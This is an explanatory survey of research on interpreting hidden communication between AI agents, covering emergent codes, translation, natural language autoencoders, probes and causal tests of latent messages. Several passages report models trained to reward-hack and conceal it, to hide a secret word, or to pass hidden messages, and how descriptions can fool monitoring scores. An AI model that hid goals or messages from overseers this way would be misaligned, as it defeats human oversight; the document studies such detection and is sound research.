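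The researchers then replaced the photographs with random noise. Agents that had trained only on photographs still succeeded 95% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In another version of the training game, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two objects, which should have encouraged them to communicate about general categories such as beavers. These agents still succeeded on noise 87% of the time. Swapping which noise image was the target changed the sender's preferred symbol for more than 99% of the pairs. The symbols therefore seemed to express a comparison between two images, perhaps "the brighter one", rather than a fixed property of either.

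Success on noise doesn't prove that the agents ignored the objects in real photographs, since they could have learned more than one method. The similarity scores make that less likely, because photographs of the same object had become less alike to the sender. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) suggests that the result is unsurprising, because agents can win such games by turning low-level image content, possibly even individual pixels, into a hash code, a short fingerprint of the data.

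If the sender had mostly used symbol 37 for photographs of beavers, an explainer might translate it as "beaver", even if the agents were comparing brightness and those photographs happened to be brighter.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, found a different obstacle in a game with simple concepts. One agent saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values. The other agent had two rounds of questions to find out two of these attributes. The agents learned to answer perfectly for the objects they trained on, but their codes depended heavily on the limits the researchers set.

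When Kottur and colleagues gave each agent 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used pairs of symbols to stand for whole objects. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a red, filled triangle. On new combinations of attributes, the agents got both answers right only 25.6% of the time. Cutting the vocabularies to 3 symbols for questions and 12 for answers raised this to 38.5%. But a symbol's meaning now depended on the question and the round, so a dictionary with one meaning per symbol would have been wrong.

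The code became easy to read only when the researchers limited the answering agent to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Symbol 1 then always meant blue when the question was about colour, and success on new combinations reached 74.4%. A designer can therefore make messages easier to translate by restricting the channel before training, but this doesn't help someone who already has the log.

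These networks had never learned a human language, whereas language-model agents start with English. The codes in GlossoGen still contained traces of it, such as L for left. The two studies are best read as warnings that training for success alone can produce such codes, not as estimates of how often agents in late 2026 would use them.

### Translating without human players

*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for people to play the game. The sender described a photograph with six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and the receiver chose among ten photographs. The translator learned from a large collection of these messages and a separate collection of English captions, without being told which caption went with which message.

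The translator was a language model that first learned English and then adapted to the code. It practised repairing damaged sentences in both languages. It also translated text from each language into the other and learned to recover the original from its own translation, a method called back-translation. This can work if the collections of text in the two languages have a similar structure, for instance if both often combine an animal with a place.

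Levy and colleagues scored the translations by how much their wording overlapped with human captions, using BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. Translations of messages from the best type of game scored 9.21, compared with 0.07 for messages from untrained agents. The same method scored 5.65 on Chinese captions, but it had far fewer of them to learn from, so the scores don't show that the invented code was easier to translate than Chinese.

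Another score, from the model CLIP, measures how well a text fits a photograph. The best translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.29 for real captions and 0.15 for translations of untrained agents' messages. They therefore covered less than a third of the gap between the untrained agents' score and that of real captions. The translations usually got the main subject right but sometimes added things that weren't in the photograph, such as "and a mouse". Levy and colleagues think the translator had learned a typical caption length and added words to reach it.

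A translation may also get the main subject right but miss what the agents were communicating. In one type of game, all ten photographs showed the same kind of thing, such as giraffes. The receiver still picked the right one 70.5% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. The word "giraffe" couldn't have helped it tell the photographs apart, and Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents used features such as camera angle, background and size. Yet a translator that learned English from captions could score well by mentioning the giraffe.

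A translator for one pair of agents may not work for another. When Levy and colleagues repeated the same game from different random starting points, the translation scores for individual photographs were uncorrelated between runs. They conclude that each pair had developed its own code. Random variation in training the translators could also have lowered the correlation, but nothing makes the agents settle on the same symbols each time.

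### Recovering a variable without naming it

Another approach tries to recover what lies behind the agents' hidden states before anyone looks for words. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, assume that a set of hidden variables $Z$, which they call thoughts, generates the hidden states $H$ of all the agents:

$$H = f(Z).$$

The function $f$ is unknown, but it has to be smooth and lose no information. In the paper's example, two agents choose how to get to the airport. Both consider speed, but only the first considers luggage and only the second considers punctuality.

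Many different sets of variables could produce the same hidden states, so fitting the data isn't enough. Zheng and colleagues favour solutions in which each number in $H$ depends on as few variables as possible. If the data also vary enough to reveal these dependencies, they prove that one can separate the variables two agents share from the variables only one of them has. One can also recover which agent depends on which variable. Let $B$ be a table with a 1 wherever a variable affects a hidden-state number and a 0 elsewhere, and let $\hat{B}$ be the estimated table. The theorem states that

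$$\hat{B} = B\,P,$$

where $P$ only changes the order of the columns.

In the airport example, the result would show that both agents use variable 2, only the first uses variable 1, and only the second uses variable 3. It wouldn't identify variable 2 as speed, because the calculation uses only the numbers in $H$, which would be the same if speed had a different name. The theorem also guarantees only that groups of variables are separated according to which agents use them. If two agents shared both speed and cost, the estimate could still contain two mixtures of speed and cost.

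To name variable 2, someone would have to change the situation, for example by asking the agents about an airport next door, and see what happens to the variable. Verbalisers are an attempt to automate this naming.

A shared variable also wouldn't prove to the manager that A had told B something. Zheng and colleagues compute the variables from hidden states that precede each round of communication, and two agents can share a variable because they read the same question. A and B might share one about price because both saw the price list.

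In tests on artificial data, where the true variables were known, the method recovered most of them. Language models offered no true values to compare with, so Zheng and colleagues measured whether agents solved more problems when they received the recovered variables. With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on difficult mathematics questions was 93.0%, compared with 75.8% for an earlier method of training several agents together. This shows that the recovered variables were useful to the agents, but not that they matched the variables that generated the hidden states.

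### What a translation can be checked against

If the log includes the delivery history A read before it sent message 37, the manager can use the test Andreas and colleagues used. She gives a colleague the translation and two delivery histories, and asks which one A had read. One correct guess proves little, but she can repeat the test on a year of messages. She should use messages the translator never trained on, since a codebook like the one Kottur and colleagues found can work perfectly on old cases and fail on new ones.

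B's orders are a weaker check on a translation of A's message. The translation can be accurate even if B's order doesn't fit it, because agents can send informative messages that their partners ignore, as Lowe and colleagues pointed out in 2019. B's order can also fit the translation for an unrelated reason, such as price.

If B's weights survive, the manager could translate the message into English and back into the code, then see whether B still reacts the same way. Levy and colleagues propose a check of this kind as future work. It would reveal whether the English had lost information B needs, but it could miss a consistent mistake. For example, a translator might always render the symbols for a dark background as "giraffe" and turn "giraffe" back into the same symbols. The receiver would get the original message and choose the right photograph, but anyone reading the English would be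 misled. A person who had to choose the photograph from the English alone would be more likely to notice the mistake.

With A's weights, she could also create cases to test which of two translations is right. If 37 might mean either "late" or "small supplier", she can give A the records of a large supplier that is often late and see whether it sends 37. Bouchacourt and Baroni used their noise images for the same purpose, because the images contained no objects for the agents to communicate about.

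If only the messages survive, she has none of these checks. A translator like the one Levy and colleagues built could still learn to turn the messages into English, but only the photographs showed that there was no mouse.

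## Turning hidden states into sentences

If agent A sent its assessment as a vector, the manager has no symbols to count or match with phrases. But a language model already takes vectors as input, so researchers can make a verbaliser by putting another model's hidden state where a token's embedding would normally go and training the language model to write sentences about it.

### Answering questions about a hidden state

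Some verbalisers learn from questions with known answers, as in LatentQA (Pan and colleagues) and Activation Oracles (Karvonen and colleagues). Each training example requires a hidden state and a fact that the state probably contains. In an example from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to put a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply. The verbaliser gets hidden states from this conversation and has to answer how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer is that the assistant presents paradoxes involving quantum mechanics.

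With a verbaliser like this, the manager could ask directly whether A's vector contains a warning about a supplier, but her question suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several question-answering verbalisers and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10% in either direction. When one verbaliser had to explain a model's answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about brand names being easy to remember. The training data was narrow, so a better-trained verbaliser might be more reliable.

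A verbaliser could also answer "yes, A warned about late deliveries" because that is what purchasing agents usually warn about. The manager can test for this by asking the same question about an unrelated vector. If the verbaliser still answers yes, she can't treat its first answer as evidence about A.

Researchers can make training examples only for cases where they know the answer, so they have to hope the verbaliser generalises to the cases where they don't. The vault problem is difficult for the same reason.

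### From state to text and back

Researchers can train a natural language autoencoder without knowing what a hidden state contains. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version, which here is an English text of fewer than 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, and Chalnev independently developed a closely related one.

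The method uses three copies of the model under study. The first stays unchanged and supplies hidden states from one layer. The second becomes the verbaliser. It reads a fixed prompt in which a hidden state replaces one token's embedding, then writes four or five short passages about that state. The third becomes the reconstructor and keeps only the layers up to the one that supplied the state. It reads the passages, and a learned linear formula turns its final hidden state into an estimate of the original state.

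Let $h$ be a hidden state, $z$ a description that the verbaliser $V$ writes for it, and $R(z)$ the state that the reconstructor builds from the description. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt state:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\big[\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\,\big].$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the original state as the correct answer. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, and the reconstruction test also supplies its reward. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each state, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to the closest reconstructions.

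Nothing in $\mathcal{L}$ requires the text to be readable. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a text that breaks off at some token and writes a summary of what a model would probably be thinking about at that point. The verbaliser learns to produce this summary from the hidden state at that token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the hidden state from the summary.

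A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to this style. It grows as the verbaliser's next-token probabilities move away from what they were after the warm start (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). The warm start and the penalty keep the descriptions in fluent English, so their fluency is no evidence that they are accurate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

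$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. Suppose guessing this average every time gives a squared error of 0.50, and the rebuilt states give 0.15. The FVE is then $1 - 0.15/0.50 = 0.70$. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

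Hidden states may differ mostly in broad features, such as the topic and style of the text, so a description that gets these right can explain most of the variance. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean the description contains 70% of the facts in the hidden state. The warning about Northgate might account for a tiny share of the variance in A's vectors and still determine what B orders.

### What the descriptions have helped people find

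Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbaliser's description of the hidden state at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit", before the model had written any of the second line. To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's hidden state at the line break:

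$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

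In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model began its reply, and often before anything in the prompt could have suggested it. The researchers guessed that the training data contained prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers, and they found such examples when they searched it. Finding them is good evidence that the descriptions were useful, because the training data existed independently of the verbaliser.

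Verbalisers can also help when a model conceals something, though not reliably. In one test, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in the systems that score models' answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to discover the model's hidden motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the model's training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with a verbaliser, and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

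The descriptions also include made-up material. The one for the couplet included the words "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which were nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn about this, calling it confabulation, and found that descriptions were right more often about themes than about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that the Opus 4.6 verbaliser's claims were right 64% of the time about the theme of a text, 28% about people or things in it, and 24% about details.

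Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. The manager needs to know which supplier has a problem, though, and a description of A's vector might be right about the problem but wrong about the supplier. The rates cover only claims about the text the model had read, because the researchers could check those claims. They don't measure how often a verbaliser is right about what a model planned or believed.

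### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object to the reconstruction test itself. They imagine a hidden state described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right state. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news leaves the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, lowers the score only as much as the new words happen to move the rebuilt state. In their terms, a description scores well for identifying the state, whether or not it correctly describes what the state does.

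A codebook is the extreme case. Suppose agent A's vector has only two numbers and takes one of three values, depending on which supplier is late. The verbaliser and the reconstructor come to use one sentence for each value.

| What A has found | A's vector | Description | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate delivers late | (1, 0) | "Orsa has raised its prices" | (1, 0) |
| Halden delivers late | (0, 1) | "Northgate delivers late" | (0, 1) |
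| Nobody delivers late | (0, 0) | "Halden has closed a sawmill" | (0, 0) |

If Orsa's prices are unchanged and Halden's sawmills are all open, every description in the table is false. But every rebuilt vector is exact, so $\mathcal{L} = 0$ and the FVE is 1. A manager who trusted this score would drop Northgate when Halden was the late supplier. Real hidden states can take far too many values for a list of sentences to rebuild each one exactly, but a longer codebook could come closer.

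Training doesn't start from such a codebook, because the warm start teaches both models roughly the normal meanings of words. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested what happens when the warm start doesn't do this. The researchers asked Claude to write false statements about each text, used these for the warm start, and trained the autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one with a normal warm start. By the end of training, only 0.7% of its claims about the text were right.

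The normal autoencoder's accuracy fell during training, from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%, while its reconstructions improved. That final accuracy is far below the figures for Opus 4.6, whose autoencoder reconstructed less well (FVE 0.61). Reconstruction scores are therefore a poor guide to which of two verbalisers is more accurate.

However, the falsely trained autoencoder was not a pure codebook, because Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when the rest of what it wrote was false. Another autoencoder, whose warm start used only the paragraph about the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few correct words may therefore account for most of the falsely trained autoencoder's FVE. The experiment also used a small, older model and only 20,000 documents.

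Training removed claims that took up space without helping the reconstruction. One variant added to every warm-start summary a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbaliser stopped writing it within the first 12% of the reinforcement learning. The sentence was the same for every hidden state, so it couldn't help the reconstructor tell them apart. A false sentence that varies with the hidden state can help, and training then gives the verbaliser no incentive to drop it.

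### Testing one claim at a time

If the reconstruction test is mainly good at identifying states, it should have trouble telling apart descriptions that differ in a single fact. Denamganaï (2026) tested this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor rebuilt a hidden state from each description, and the description whose rebuilt state was closer to the real one won. This method has an advantage over a human reader, who cannot compare a description with the hidden state.

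The verbaliser's descriptions of 40 hidden states, each from a different conversation, won all 320 comparisons with descriptions from other conversations. Denamganaï then had a language model alter one claim in each description, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of comparisons with the altered version, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 conversations in this part of the test, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing. The altered descriptions still identified the right hidden state among 40 in 94.9% of cases, compared with 95.0% for the originals.

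Changing one claim increased the angle between the rebuilt and the real state by 0.06 degrees on average, while lightly rewording the description without changing any claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. The judge was therefore more sensitive to wording than to whether a claim was true.

For this comparison, Denamganaï assumed that the verbaliser's original descriptions were true, but the low accuracy in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which trained its own autoencoder for the same model, makes this doubtful. If the original claim was also false, the judge had no reason to prefer it, and such cases would pull the result towards 50%. The conclusion that the score hardly reacts to a single changed claim still holds, because it doesn't depend on which version was true.

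Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined the same kind of autoencoder more closely. For each of 1,517 specific claims, the paper measures how much the reconstruction score falls when someone reverses only that claim:

$$\Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c}).$$

Here $r(z)$ is the score of the full description and $r(z_{\neg c})$ is its score after claim $c$ is reversed. The descriptions scored 0.84 overall, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but reversing a claim noticeably lowered the score for only about 2% of the claims. The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected only 28% of the time a topic known to be in the hidden state.

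Many of the specific facts may not have been in the hidden states. Dingeto trained probes to read the states directly, and the probes were about three times less accurate for specific facts than for the general topic. If the facts were missing, no verbaliser could have recovered them, and a faithful description would have left them out. For example, if A's vector records only that one supplier is unreliable, a description that names Northgate is a guess.

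Dingeto also found something close to the codebook in small models trained on artificial stories and market scenes. Dingeto had generated the texts, so the true content of each hidden state was known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. An independently trained reconstructor mostly couldn't use this wording, but it could use the true claims.

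The larger autoencoders show few signs of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the autoencoders' descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. Denamganaï likewise found that a rewrite by another model usually did little damage. The manager could use an independent reconstructor as a further check, but it would not catch a false claim that has no effect on the score.

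### Using a description to change behaviour

The best evidence for the descriptions comes from experiments that act on them. The rabbit experiment is one, but adding "mouse" to a hidden state might make any model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a hidden state at the end of the formula, and added the resulting difference to that state. With this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect.

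The edit mentioned neither a particular number nor a new instruction to choose odd ones, so it probably affected how the model represented the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the added vector may have worked like a new sentence in the prompt, telling the model that even numbers carry a penalty. On that reading, the experiment shows that this part of the state can influence the choice, but not that "belief" is the right word for it. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

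For the timber order, whether the vector's content made a difference matters more than whether we call it a "belief". But adding new content to a state can change behaviour even if the original description was wrong, so a more demanding version of the test replaces the whole hidden state with one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6's couplet, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 when the researchers used an autoencoder for the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

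*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) combines reading and intervention in another way. It extends the Jacobian lens from single tokens to phrases such as "black hole". The model proposes phrases, and the method scores each one by comparing its representation with the hidden state, so a phrase can't score highly just because the model is likely to generate it. Swapping one phrase's representation for another's shifted the model's answers in the predicted direction.

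The right phrase was among the ten best candidates in 36.6% or 54.5% of tests on average, depending on the lens. Adding the right phrase to the candidates raised this to between 80% and 99% across models and lenses, so the method was better at recognising the phrase than at finding it. The manager could propose "late delivery" and "preferred supplier" and compare their scores, but she might not think to propose "instruction hidden in a bid".

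### Making a model's states easier to check

Dingeto's alternative is to train the model that produces the hidden states, so that certain facts are easy to read from them. The method, RECAP, attaches simple predictors to one layer during training. Each predictor has to read a chosen fact from the hidden state, and its errors count towards the training loss of the whole model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}.$$

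The weight $w$ controls how much training favours making the facts readable over ordinary language prediction. For the timber company, the facts could be whether each of the three suppliers delivers late. After training, someone fits a new probe, not used in training, to check the verbaliser's claims.

In the small artificial setting, new probes could read all the chosen facts, and new verbalisers stated them correctly almost every time. The private codes disappeared, and the model was barely worse at predicting language. Directly rewarding the verbaliser for claims that the reconstruction depends on had not worked, because the verbaliser learned to raise its score by rearranging its sentences, without making the reconstruction depend on more of its claims.

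The results were more mixed for Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. Probes read the chosen content reliably, but verbalisers stated it correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, though the untreated model almost never did. The probe was a better check, scoring a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the special training.

Dingeto then let an adversary edit the descriptions to include lies while keeping a high reconstruction score. The adversary removed about 87% of the usual penalty for lies. The probe still ranked true claims above lies 95% of the time, but for the untreated model this fell to 51%, about the same as guessing.

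The main limitation is that someone has to choose the facts in advance. In the Pythia experiments, the facts were whether certain words appeared in a text, which is much simpler than whether one agent warned another. The company could train A so that a probe can read which supplier is late, which would be a better check than any reconstruction score. But this training wouldn't help with a doctored bid if nobody had thought to include that, or with a vector that A sent before the training.

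### Reading agent A's vector

The verbalisers described above mostly learned from the hidden states of a single model reading ordinary text. A's vector may differ from these states in ways that make a description of it less reliable.

The first difficulty is that the verbaliser may read a different layer from the one used in the exchange. Interlat sends hidden states from the last layer, while the released verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B reads an earlier one, layer 20. A verbaliser for the wrong layer can miss important content. In the auditing test, descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned the errors the model was exploiting, while descriptions from a later layer mentioned only some of the resulting habits.

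If the company can rerun A, it can save the hidden state from the right layer at the same position. However, that state is not the message itself, and A's later layers may have added or removed something before the vector reached B. LatentMAS and C2C pass on keys and values, which these verbalisers can't take as input. In those cases, the company could rerun B with the cache B received and read B's hidden states instead.

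It could also train a new verbaliser on A's messages, but the usual warm start needs text for Claude to summarise. The version of Interlat that begins with a written plan provides such text, but when a sender feeds its hidden states back into itself, the only text is its original prompt. A summary of that prompt would be a guess about the message, and the verbaliser would learn to repeat such guesses.

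If the two agents trained together, B may also have learned to respond to features of A's vectors that have no role in ordinary text. A verbaliser made from A's original model could then describe the familiar part of the vector fluently and leave out the part that changed the order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method also scales every vector to a standard length, so the description can't reflect anything A encoded in the vector's length.

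One way to focus on what B received would be to run B with and without the vector, subtract one hidden state from the other, and give the verbaliser the difference. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that verbalisers can handle such arithmetic. The researchers combined hidden states in the pattern of "king" minus "man" plus "woman" and checked whether the description contained "queen". Across four models and many such analogies, 80% to 87% of descriptions contained the expected word when the hidden states were taken at the words themselves. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

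They also subtracted an original model's states from those of a version that had learned to conceal a secret word. For most of these models, the verbaliser's descriptions of the difference revealed the word. A single hidden word is easier to recover than a message about three suppliers, but the result suggests that a difference between two runs of B could be worth reading.

A verbaliser can still work after its model is fine-tuned. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an autoencoder could usually read lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model without retraining, although the reconstructions became noticeably worse for the largest of the four models. Dingeto found that probes fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further training steps, but a simple linear correction restored them, so the information was still there in a different form. If the company updates A every month, it should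 keep the matching verbaliser or probe with each version of the weights.

Length could be another obstacle. A verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so 80 latent steps would produce about 40,000 tokens, or some 30,000 words. The manager would probably ask another AI to summarise them, and that summary would also need checking. A manager who read only a sample might miss the important hidden state. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of a model's long responses, they sometimes missed its suspicion that it was being tested, even though the model had written it down.

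Before relying on a description of A's vector, the manager can test the verbaliser on messages whose content she controls. She can give A invented delivery histories, each with either Northgate, Halden or Orsa delivering late, and have someone match each description to its history. If the verbaliser writes "Northgate delivers late" for all of them, it has learned what these messages are usually about, and its description of the original vector is no evidence against Northgate.

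## Testing an account by changing the message

Suppose the verbaliser passes that test, so the manager has good reason to believe that A's vector contained a warning about Northgate. She still doesn't know why B ordered from Halden. B might have ignored the vector and followed a rule of its own, such as never buying from the cheapest bidder. To find out, someone has to give B a different message and see whether it places a different order.

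### Informative messages that change nothing

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where those messages change the other agent's behaviour. Surprisingly, they found that agents can learn to signal even when no other agent listens.

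Their agents were small networks that played a game in pairs. Each chose an action, and a table of payoffs determined what both earned. The payoffs changed every round, and both agents could see them. Before acting, the agents sent each other a symbol. Lowe and colleagues measured how much an agent's message $m$ revealed about its own next action $a$:

$$\text{SC} = \sum_{a,\,m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

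This score, called speaker consistency, is zero if messages and actions are unrelated. With two equally common actions, it reaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if the action can always be predicted from the message. In games with two actions, the trained agents scored 0.20, so an outsider who learned the code could have partly predicted their actions from their messages.

The researchers then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. The score was still 0.20, although no message could have helped the agents. In the normal game, too, changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice in 89% of two-action games and 99.9% of eight-action games. The payoffs already revealed most of the information in the message.

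The signalling was a side effect of the design. One network produced both the action and the message from the same internal features, so the two were related even if the part that chose messages was never trained. When separate networks produced the action and the message, the score fell to 0.03.

Similarly, A's vector could contain Northgate's lateness because A had worked it out for its own purposes. A translation of the vector would then be correct but explain nothing about B's order. This problem hardly arises in the games that researchers use to study invented codes because, as *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out, players need a working code to succeed in a referential game. B, however, had the prices and could have placed an order without any message.

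### Four messages for one receiver

Zhang and Emu test whether the receiving agent uses the message in LatentMAS, the system in which one agent passes its KV cache to the next. For each benchmark question, they give the same receiver the actual message, no message, a message the sender produced for another question of similar length, or a message the receiver produced itself with the same amount of computation.

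They define five measures:

| Measure | What it compares | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling (PS) | The actual message with a fact about the sender, such as whether its own answer was right | Whether the message contains that fact |
| Positive listening (PL) | The receiver's predictions with the actual message and with none | Whether getting a message matters |
| Causal influence of communication (CIC) | Its predictions with the actual message and another question's message | Whether it matters which message it gets |
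| Content-attributable gain (CAG) | Its accuracy with the actual message and another question's message | Whether the right content helps |
| Self-substitution gap (SSG) | Its accuracy with the actual message and its own message | Whether a second agent helps |

PS is a mutual information, like speaker consistency, but the paper gives no results for it. PL and CIC measure how far apart two sets of token probabilities are, and CAG and SSG are differences in percentage points.

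Let $U$ be the receiver's accuracy. The overall effect of communicating splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{actual}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + \underbrace{(U_{\text{actual}} - U_{\text{other}})}_{\text{CAG}}.$$

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures for Qwen3-4B were

$$-1.00 = -6.17 + 5.17.$$

Suppose the receiver solves 80% of the problems with no message, 73.83% with a message written for a different question, and 79% with the right message. Receiving a message then lowers accuracy, and the right message's content makes up for most of the loss. Someone who compared only 80% with 79% would miss both effects and conclude that the message barely mattered.

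On MATH-500, which has harder problems, the same model gained from communicating:

$$15.00 = 8.33 + 6.67.$$

Zhang and Emu used 60 of these problems, so 15 points is a net gain of nine problems. On average, the receiver would have gained five of those nine from a message about a different problem. An account that attributed all nine to what the sender had worked out would be wrong about more than half of them.

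The content of a message may also be useful even if the receiver didn't need the sender to produce it. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 2.00 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, although the 95% interval for this difference includes zero. The account "A worked it out and told B" could be true even if B would have done as well by spending the same effort on the problem without A.

These samples are small. The MATH-500 results come from a single run, and the 95% interval for the 6.67 points is 0.42 to 12.50. With the larger Qwen3-8B, both parts of the GSM8K result changed sign, to $1.67 = 3.96 - 2.29$. That could be a real difference between the models or mostly noise.

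### When the receiver needs the message

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) audited LatentMAS on a larger scale, with 500 questions and five runs per test. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 1.52 points higher with the right message than with another question's message. For Qwen3-8B, the difference was zero. The two audits used different questions and settings, but the larger one suggests that noise inflated some of Zhang and Emu's figures.

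The effects may be so small because the receiver could already solve the problems. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a task that it couldn't solve alone. The sender sees four made-up facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver sees only a question that gives one signal word and asks which of four names goes with it. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B answered correctly on this task and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that it can often answer alone.

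| What the receiver got | Made-up facts | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| The right message | 100% | 75.2% |
| A message from another example | 11.1% | 74.8% |
| A message about irrelevant facts | 24.3% | – |
| A message of zeros | 1.8% | 60.5% |
| No message | – | 64.2% |

Random guessing among four names would be right 25% of the time, so 11.1% is surprisingly low. The receiver scored below that because it relied on the wrong message. About 64% of its answers matched the option that was correct in the other example, compared with 21% to 23% when the message contained irrelevant facts.

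On MedQA, communicating raised accuracy by 11 points, but the second agent did almost as well with a message about a different question. The gain therefore doesn't show that the first agent had worked out the diagnosis and passed it on, as an explainer might say. Part of the benefit was better formatting. Without a message, 554 of the second agent's 2,500 answers were in a form the scoring program couldn't read, compared with 34 when it got the right message.

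Even on the made-up facts, it isn't clear that the sender's own thinking reached the receiver. A LatentMAS cache includes everything in the sender's prompt, so the receiver may have read the facts there. When Cheng and colleagues passed on only the vectors the sender generated, accuracy fell to about 3.5%, but most of the answers also became unreadable, so this result doesn't settle the question. For the timber order, the account "B read the delivery histories in A's cache" would give B more responsibility for the conclusion than "A warned B" would.

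Cheng and colleagues also ran the task on two other systems. KVComm, which passes on the cache from 11 of 36 layers, scored 31.6% with the right message and 22.6% with a wrong one. C2C, which corrects the receiver's cache through a trained fuser, scored 23.0% and 22.7%. The receiver got at least 498 of 500 questions right when the researchers put the facts into its prompt as text.

So if A and B had communicated through this version of C2C, the manager would have reason to doubt any account in which A told B a specific fact, even before looking at its details. The test covered one released pair of models and one kind of fact, though putting the facts in short paragraphs gave a similar result. Cheng and colleagues don't conclude that C2C's published gains are mistaken.

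### Swapping a single fact

Replacing a whole message can show that something in it mattered, but not what. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) changed one fact at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, rather than writing from left to right like an ordinary model. The researchers trained small add-ons that let two such models exchange vectors between passes.

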